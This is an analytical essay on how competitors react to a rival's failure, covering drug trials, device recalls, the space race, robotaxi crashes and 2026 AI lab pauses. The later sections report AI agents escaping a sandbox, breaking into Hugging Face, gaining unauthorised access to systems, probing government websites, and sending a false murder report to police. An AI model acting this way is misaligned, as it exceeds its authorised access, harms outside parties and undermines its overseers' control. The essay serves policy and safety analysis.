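Contagion was strongest among firms whose closest competitor failed. They were twice as likely to give up, even though having one fewer rival for the same patients should have encouraged them to continue. Krieger's explanation is that a failure in the same disease is more informative, since a side effect that rules out a drug for one illness may be acceptable for another.

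A cancer drug from Incyte failed in 2018. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of its own drug, which acted on the same target, and cited the failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of a similar drug that it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

However, most firms carried on. If firms ended 2.5% of projects each quarter, about 95% would survive the six months after even the most relevant failure. Krieger estimates that if firms had been unable to learn from competitors, they would have ended 129 fewer projects over the whole period, or about 5% of the total. This learning still redirected more than $2 billion.

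Krieger assumes that a firm continues a project if its chance of success, multiplied by the payoff, is high enough. If n firms would otherwise share a market equally, one firm's failure multiplies each survivor's payoff by n/(n − 1). The project then becomes less attractive only if the failure also cuts its chance of success by more than a fraction 1/n of its previous value. If the chance was 16%, a fall to 14.4% would cancel the gain with ten firms, but with two firms it would have to fall to 8%. This fits Krieger's finding that, in markets with few competitors, firms were less likely than usual to end a project after the failure of a competitor that used a different technology.

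Firms that had entered phase II before the failed competitor reacted at least as strongly to failures of the same technology as firms that had entered later. But projects that had already reached phase III, the final stage of trials, showed no response to phase II failures. Krieger suggests that firms rely less on public evidence as they collect their own results. An AI developer slightly ahead of a rival might therefore take the rival's accident seriously, while one that has already tested much more advanced systems might dismiss it. Dismissing it would be justified only if the developer's own tests could have revealed the same fault.

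Firms also reacted less if they expected more news from other competitors' tests. A failure in a different disease raised the rate at which firms ended projects by about 85% when few other competitors were testing the same technology, but by only 7% to 16%, depending on the statistical controls, when many were. Firms with many such competitors also ended 24% more projects in general, which suggests they had been willing to try riskier ones. As in Keller and Rady's theory of breakdowns, having others test the same technology can encourage a firm to experiment.

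Two firms testing similar drugs might fail at about the same time without learning from each other. Krieger checks for this by looking only at projects too young to have finished their trials, and gets similar results. Terminations also rose only after the competitor's announcement. These checks make learning the more likely explanation, though they don't show that the firms were right to stop.

A failed trial also doesn't always reveal a problem that rival drugs share. Krieger cites research on 142 drug projects at AstraZeneca, where only about half of the clinical safety failures were traced to the drug's intended target. The rest came from side effects elsewhere in the body, which another drug with the same target might not have.

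### Device makers after a competitor's recall

Medical device makers responded in the opposite way. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, a working paper by Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), examined how recalls affected the time between a firm's applications to sell new products in the United States. The data run from 2003 to 2015 and include 16,456 applications for incremental products, which resemble devices already on the market, and 191 for major ones. Ball and colleagues counted the recalls in the two years before each application and controlled for differences between firms, products and years.

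Firms waited an average of 160 days between incremental applications. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's own recalls lengthened that wait by 75 days, while a one-standard-deviation increase in its competitors' recalls shortened it by 42 days. Firms responded most strongly to rivals' recalls in markets with few competitors, as one would expect if each firm there had more market share to gain.

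For major products, the overall effect of competitors' recalls was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Applications seemed to arrive much sooner after more closely related recalls, by 258 days for recalls in the same device class and 335 days for recalls of the same product. These large estimates are based on only 191 applications, so they may be unreliable.

The working paper gives the example of Guidant, which recalled several implantable heart defibrillators in 2005 after patients died. Guidant did not apply to sell another new defibrillator for six years, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in quick succession.

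A later version, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, reports a smaller effect. When competitors' recalls rose by one standard deviation, firms submitted new products a little over two weeks earlier, but only if they were publicly traded or had a broad range of products. A firm may therefore need both spare resources and investor pressure to exploit a competitor's trouble. The study found no sign that how quickly firms submitted products after a recall predicted the quality of later products.

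Ball and colleagues think device makers differed from Krieger's drug developers because a failed trial can cast doubt on a whole approach to treating a disease, whereas a recall usually affects a product whose basic design has worked for years. Competitors can therefore blame the recall on the manufacturer. Gross margins in the device industry also often exceed 80%, which made it attractive to move quickly.

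Recalls are also routine. In the sample of incremental products, a firm's competitors had about 345 recalls in two years, so engineers probably learned little from a typical one. The 2023 study of bankruptcies lists estimates of how much a recall lowers the company's own share price, all below 1%. A rival's serious AI accident would be rarer and more surprising, and the leader could learn more from it.

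The type of failure matters even within the device industry. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines lawsuits over harmful devices. After a lawsuit, both the defendant and other firms in the same device category introduced fewer new products, but firms in other categories did not, and patenting did not slow. According to Galasso and Luo's summary of the research, the decline was temporary and product safety improved. After a lawsuit, every maker of similar devices has reason to think it might be sued next, so competitors share the risk more than they do after a recall. By this reasoning, an AI accident that leads to large legal damages might slow competitors more than an equally harmful one that doesn't.

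Competitors can also respond without changing their speed. *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Akari, Chatterjee and Higgins, 2024) found that firms whose products had problems increased their research and their spending on safety, and that competitors appeared to learn from them and do the same. *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls* describes a less useful response. Because a recall makes doctors and patients doubt a whole category of drugs, competitors often have to defend the category with marketing. An AI developer might likewise respond to a rival's accident by advertising its own safety, whether or not that safety had improved.

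### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

In the race to the Moon, the competitors were states, and both had fatal accidents within three months. On 27 January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. On 24 April, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed. The United States was ahead by most measures, so the first accident happened to the leader and the second to its rival.

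The Soviet Union could learn a great deal about the American accident because NASA's review board published a detailed report in April 1967 and Congress held public hearings. The fire had spread quickly because the cabin contained pure oxygen, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. Soyuz used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen similar to ordinary air, so Soviet engineers had reason to regard the main hazard as specific to Apollo.

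The United States learned much less about Soyuz 1. The Soviet government announced Komarov's death the same day and blamed tangled parachute lines, but did not publish a comparable investigation. It also kept an even more relevant accident secret until 1986. The trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko had died in 1961 after a fire in a chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. Earlier disclosure might have made NASA more careful, although American engineers already knew that oxygen fires were dangerous.

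The Apollo 1 fire does not appear to have slowed the Soviet programme. Soyuz 1 took off less than three months later, even though all three earlier uncrewed flight attempts had gone badly wrong. One spacecraft was lost during its return, one launch attempt ended in an explosion on the pad, and the third spacecraft came back with a hole burned through its heat shield. Apollo had just halted its crewed flights, so the Soviet Union had time for another uncrewed test, but it did not carry one out.

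The Soviet decision to launch Soyuz 1 after the Apollo 1 fire resembles the gamble a laggard takes in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. The Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years, during which the United States had completed ten crewed Gemini missions. However, Soviet planners had been preparing the flight before the fire, so the fire can't explain why they wanted to launch; at most, it didn't change their minds.

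An American response to Soyuz 1 is even harder to find. NASA had already stopped crewed flights and was redesigning its spacecraft because of its own accident. Both countries sent crews into space again in October 1968, about 21 months after the Apollo accident and 18 months after Soyuz 1. Because the halts overlapped, nobody can tell whether NASA would have slowed down or sped up if the Soviet Union alone had had an accident.

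A rival's progress had a more visible effect than its failures. In the second half of 1968, NASA decided to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, earlier than planned, mainly because the lunar lander was late. American intelligence reports that the Soviet Union was preparing its own crewed flight around the Moon added urgency.

### Private losses and shared disasters

None of these failures threatened competitors the way a disaster does in a race model. A drug developer can avoid losing its own money on a hopeless project by stopping. An AI developer that stops is still exposed to a shared disaster if another developer continues, so the same evidence could make it less cautious than a drug company, even though it has far more to lose.

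Regulation also limits what can be learned about risk from the device study. New devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration before they can be sold, so a firm that wanted to exploit a competitor's recall still had to pass a safety review. AI developers that face no such review could respond to a rival's setback by cutting precautions as well as by working faster.

There are few leading AI developers, which would strengthen the competition effect. Under the calculation based on Krieger's framework, if one of three equal developers exits, continuing becomes less attractive to the other two only if the exit lowers their estimated chance of success by more than a third. A temporary halt would benefit them less, so a smaller loss of confidence would be enough to outweigh the gain.

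Drug developers can also interpret a rival's failure more easily than AI developers can. They announce each drug's target early and usually have to report that a project has ended, so a competitor can quickly tell whether its own drug relies on the same idea. AI developers have no agreed way of classifying training methods or safeguards, and they keep many details secret. After a rival's accident, a leader may not know whether its own systems share the fault until the rival or an outside investigator explains what went wrong.

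## How AI developers and governments reacted to a competitor's accident

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian. Uber stopped testing on public roads until 20 December, when it sent a few cars back out in Pittsburgh. Its rivals Waymo, which led the field, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, kept testing.

Nvidia, Toyota and a start-up called nuTonomy paused testing, but for different reasons. Nvidia supplied Uber with chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said good engineers should wait to see what they could learn from the accident. Toyota said it was concerned about the emotional effect on its test drivers. nuTonomy stopped because the city of Boston asked it to, and resumed within weeks. Only Nvidia's pause clearly reflects a higher perceived risk, though all three would have looked to outsiders like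 caution about the technology.

Waymo treated the risk as specific to Uber. Within a week of the accident, its chief executive, John Krafcik, said he was confident that Waymo's cars would have handled the situation. He had some grounds for this. The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to drive 13 miles without a human driver intervening, while Waymo had reported an average of about 5,600 miles in California. Federal investigators later found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

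Nine days after the crash, Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar, but a deal of that size takes months to negotiate. Waymo started a small paid service near Phoenix in December and waited until October 2020 to offer the general public rides without a safety driver. Its lead over Uber had grown by at least nine months, and the company doesn't seem to have sped up as a result. But Uber had been so far behind that its setback may have made little difference to Waymo.

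On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. It returned to the roads in 2024 only with human drivers, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December. Until then, Waymo could not know whether its rival had stopped temporarily or for good.

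Waymo provided about 10,000 trips a week in May 2023 and planned to provide ten times as many by summer 2024. It passed 100,000 a week in August 2024, roughly on schedule, so the loss of its closest rival does not appear to have sped up or slowed its growth. A California regulator suspended Waymo's application to expand, but approved it in March 2024.

### July and August 2026: one disclosure leads to another

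The accidents of 2026 happened to developers that were closer together. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. It is less clear which was ahead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic led in the spring, but its lead may have been small by July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

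Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar accidents of its own. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. None of the race models includes the possibility that a rival's accident leads a developer to discover accidents of its own.

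Anthropic then paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests too. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Anthropic had already found incidents of its own by then, so it might have paused even if OpenAI had not had an accident.

One part of Anthropic's response is easier to trace to OpenAI's accident. Anthropic's models had reached the internet because an outside testing company had left access open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment, or sandbox. Anthropic says OpenAI's accident showed that it also needed to strengthen the sandbox itself. It learned about a fault that its own accidents had not revealed, much as drug developers learned from their competitors' failed trials.

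Some of Anthropic's safety work began before the accidents. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work. Counting everything in the August statement as a reaction to OpenAI would therefore overestimate the effect.

On 18 August, OpenAI had described its own slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI reported high costs and delays, and estimated that new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

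The same post gave a second reason for the slowdown. An unreleased model, Astra, may have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Competitors therefore learned that OpenAI had lost some time and that it had a very capable model in development. A competitor that had thought it was far ahead could have concluded that its lead was smaller, even as OpenAI paused.

Staff pressure may also explain the pauses. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and that some people in the industry saw the later pauses as a direct result. Nolan also describes the two companies as competing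 to appear attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

The pause was a change for Anthropic, which had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

Other developers kept releasing models. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026), and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026). Both releases came close to OpenAI's pause, but the companies must have done most of the training before they knew about it. OpenAI, which had the accident, began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it didn't stop launching products for long either.

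### September and October: agreement in public and a second pause

On 12 September, Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a large group of agents could work together on attacks nobody had requested. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

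Amodei rejected the idea that the accident concerned only OpenAI. He argued that every frontier developer should act as if it had suffered the same incident, in effect treating the risk as fully shared. This is the clearest statement by a competitor that the accident had raised its estimate of the danger, although Amodei also had the first reason, which did not depend on OpenAI.

The commitments made by Anthropic's CEO were more limited than his diagnosis. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, but the second step, slowing development across the industry, depended on other companies. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the US government would have to exempt competitors from antitrust law so that they could discuss a common pace. A third step would involve authoritarian governments.

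Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* distinguishes this reply from support for any specific policy. Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. The executives gave up little by agreeing, since none of them had to slow down unless the others did.

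On 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each developer can respond to danger by itself. Race models support this view only if a developer's own losses are large enough to make it careful, or if its risks don't affect anyone else.

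OpenAI again paused training of its latest models on 25 September. One of its models had gained limited internet access during training earlier that month, and the company had just disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. Three days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company did so because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in tests.

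OpenAI's pause was short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of agents to search for weaknesses in its defences. The company did not announce this until 23 October. A competitor that relied on public statements would have thought the pause lasted about three weeks longer than it did. Such lags make agreements harder to sustain.

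OpenAI resumed training under tighter rules. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company decided to train its most capable models without internet access because the search had found flaws in almost every service that still gave its models some connection. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic took a similar step in October, ending live internet access for internal evaluations of its agents after a review uncovered more incidents, including a false murder report that one agent sent to the police. Anthropic had begun that review in July, so OpenAI's first accident probably contributed to the decision, but Anthropic was again responding mainly to faults in its own systems.

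Competitors did not obviously speed up in response to the September pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, before OpenAI announced the pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026) and initially restricted access to it. The restriction might reflect greater concern about risk, but Google could have decided on it before any of these accidents.

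### November: a delay without an accident

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier system. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Its start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing capabilities to safety and related work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued and would make up part of the lost time.

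The delay looks more like a leader using its room for caution than anything Anthropic did in the summer. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also argues that a company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices when it leads, although leading speeds up the field. He thinks stopping development altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

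The delay is about as long as "Racing to the precipice" would suggest. The two OpenAI training pauses with known dates lasted about three weeks in total. In the paper's model, if enmity is 0.5, a leader can add precautions that take twice as long as its rival's setback without being overtaken, which here means about six weeks. But the enmity value is arbitrary, and there is no evidence that Anthropic made any such calculation.

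The timing gives further reasons for doubt. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already told investors in a document on 26 October that it would delay by more than a month to protect the model from theft. The document also listed safety measures as something that might slow its progress relative to competitors. The company's shares started trading on 19 November, and eleven days later it announced the delay as a safety measure. Nobody outside the company can verify the original or the new start date.

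*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped after the delay was announced, and Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7%. But MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that same day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy it. It would therefore be hard for an event study to separate the effect of the delay from that of the purchases, and the rise doesn't show that investors approved of slowing down.

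Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable successors. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. According to Tech Trenches, he wants Congress to impose this longer wait on every frontier developer. Anthropic was therefore willing to wait alone for only about a sixth to a quarter as long as it would accept under a common rule. The comparison is rough because the company called its own rule an experiment, but there are few other measures of how much competition limits a developer's caution.

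OpenAI published its own proposals hours later. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and that both companies acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. OpenAI said the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reports that OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious developers are not at a disadvantage.

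OpenAI also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. This would help competitors judge how far ahead or behind they were. Whether that makes the race safer depends on how close the developers are to each other, according to the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

### Fear, lead or something else

The table sets out the evidence for each explanation. "Own accidents" includes cases that a company discovered only after OpenAI's disclosure.

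| Reaction | Evidence of higher perceived risk | Evidence that a wider lead mattered | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Strong, since it cites OpenAI's disclosure | None | Own accidents, staff pressure |
| Amodei's September essay | Strong, since he asks all developers to treat the accident as their own | None | AI speeding up AI research, coming share sale |
| Meta's delay of Muse | Some, since it cites safety and security | None | Own accident |
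| Meta's and xAI's August releases | None | Weak, from timing alone | Training finished before the pause |
| Google's restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon | Weak | None | Earlier plans |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Some, but it denies that an incident was the cause | Weak, from timing and its talk of being in front | Theft of models, share listing |

No developer said that it had slowed down or sped up because OpenAI had fallen behind. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's delay didn't affect any developer's pace, because a company has little reason to admit exploiting a rival's accident. Companies can more easily present caution as responsible than justify speeding up to take advantage of the accident, so their public statements probably overstate the role of fear.

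The accidents also had a cause in common. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that one outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The companies therefore shared part of the risk, and each had a reason to check its tests as soon as another had trouble. For the same reason, they might all have changed their testing at about the same time even if none had learned anything from the others.

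The AI developers also faced much of the same outside pressure. Condon reports that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing them to slow down, and Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes a federal investigation of several companies. If every developer becomes more careful because it expects new rules, comparing them will not show how each responded to its rival.

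### The United States and China

The accidents happened at American companies while the United States was ahead of China, so in the race between governments they set back the leader rather than its rival. They could frighten both governments, but if they changed the American lead at all, they narrowed it.

President Donald Trump refused to slow AI development. According to Alberto, Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that whoever wins AI wins. After OpenAI's September pause, Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and intended to keep its lead. Condon also reports that Trump considered fears about AI exaggerated.

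This is the only case in which a leader cited its lead as a reason to continue. It fits *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, in which a leader that sees little danger races no matter how far ahead it is. Trump's low estimate of the risk would be enough alone to produce that result, so his comments don't show whether a smaller lead would have made him more willing to slow down.

Trump's administration did support some voluntary measures. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help companies learn whether their competitors are careful, but they do not set a common pace.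 In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a common pace reduces the danger most.

In his November essay, Amodei urges Congress to go further by requiring risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and by limiting how fast developers can use AI to improve AI. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to change. A law that delayed every American developer equally would preserve the gaps between them, but not the gap with China.

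China's state-run press was hostile to the American proposal for a slowdown. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The newspaper was responding to Amodei's essay, and its response cannot show what Chinese leaders had concluded about the accidents.

The bargain in *The IAEA Solution* helps explain the hostility. In that bargain, the leader shares technology with the laggard. Amodei proposed cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which limit China's access to advanced chips. China would agree to help preserve the leader's position without getting shared technology, the laggard's main reason to accept the bargain.

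Chinese developers continued to release models. DeepSeek introduced an experimental one on 21 August (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8*, 2026), and Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 series in September (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). The companies had probably planned both releases before the American accidents, or too soon afterwards to have learned much from them. If Chinese companies' agents were less capable, those companies also had less reason than Anthropic to think they shared OpenAI's problem.

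The United States and China agreed to exchange information. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei describes the channel as an incident reporting hotline. China called the talks simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

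Such a channel mainly affects perceived risk. If a Chinese developer had an accident, American officials might hear about it sooner and could judge whether American systems had the same fault. The channel could also help each side learn that the other had stopped, which matters in *Racing to Ruin*, but only if reports included what the developer had halted and for how long.

### Which prediction fits best

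Anthropic and OpenAI behaved most like the developers in models where companies will slow down together but do much less alone, as in the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues and the middle range of hazard in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Both companies said the danger had grown and asked for common rules, and each made limited changes without waiting for them. Zuckerberg's reply and Trump's refusal show how easily a joint slowdown could fail if some players do not share the fear.

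Tan's more pessimistic view of warning shots also helps explain why the pauses lasted only weeks, releases continued and the White House accord was voluntary. Amodei's case against stopping resembles the saviour premium, except that he worries about authoritarian states, rather than OpenAI, going first. Developers might have slowed for longer if either government had changed the rewards for being first.

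The accidents barely test whether a wider lead encourages caution or racing. In the main example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, if the leader is one year ahead and its rival loses three weeks, the lowest hazard at which the leader paces rises from 0.703 to 0.712, just over 1%. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the added fear would outweigh this if the leader saw even a one-in-forty chance that it shared its rival's risk. If OpenAI had lost six months, the threshold would still rise by only about 10%, and a one-in-five chance would be enough. Developers would therefore be expected to slow down after these accidents whether the model assumes that leads encourage racing or caution.

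Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September 2026, after the summer's accidents, so its fit with events is also less impressive than a successful forecast would be. And a promise to slow down if everyone else does is hard to test. Tech Trenches had described Anthropic's earlier version of that promise as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one competitor would always refuse.

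A better test would need a leader with no serious accident of its own and a close rival that stopped for many months. Waymo came closest in 2023, and it neither slowed down nor clearly sped up. But even the worst crash by its rival Cruise could not have destroyed Waymo too, so Waymo had much less reason than an AI developer would to fear what its competitors did next.
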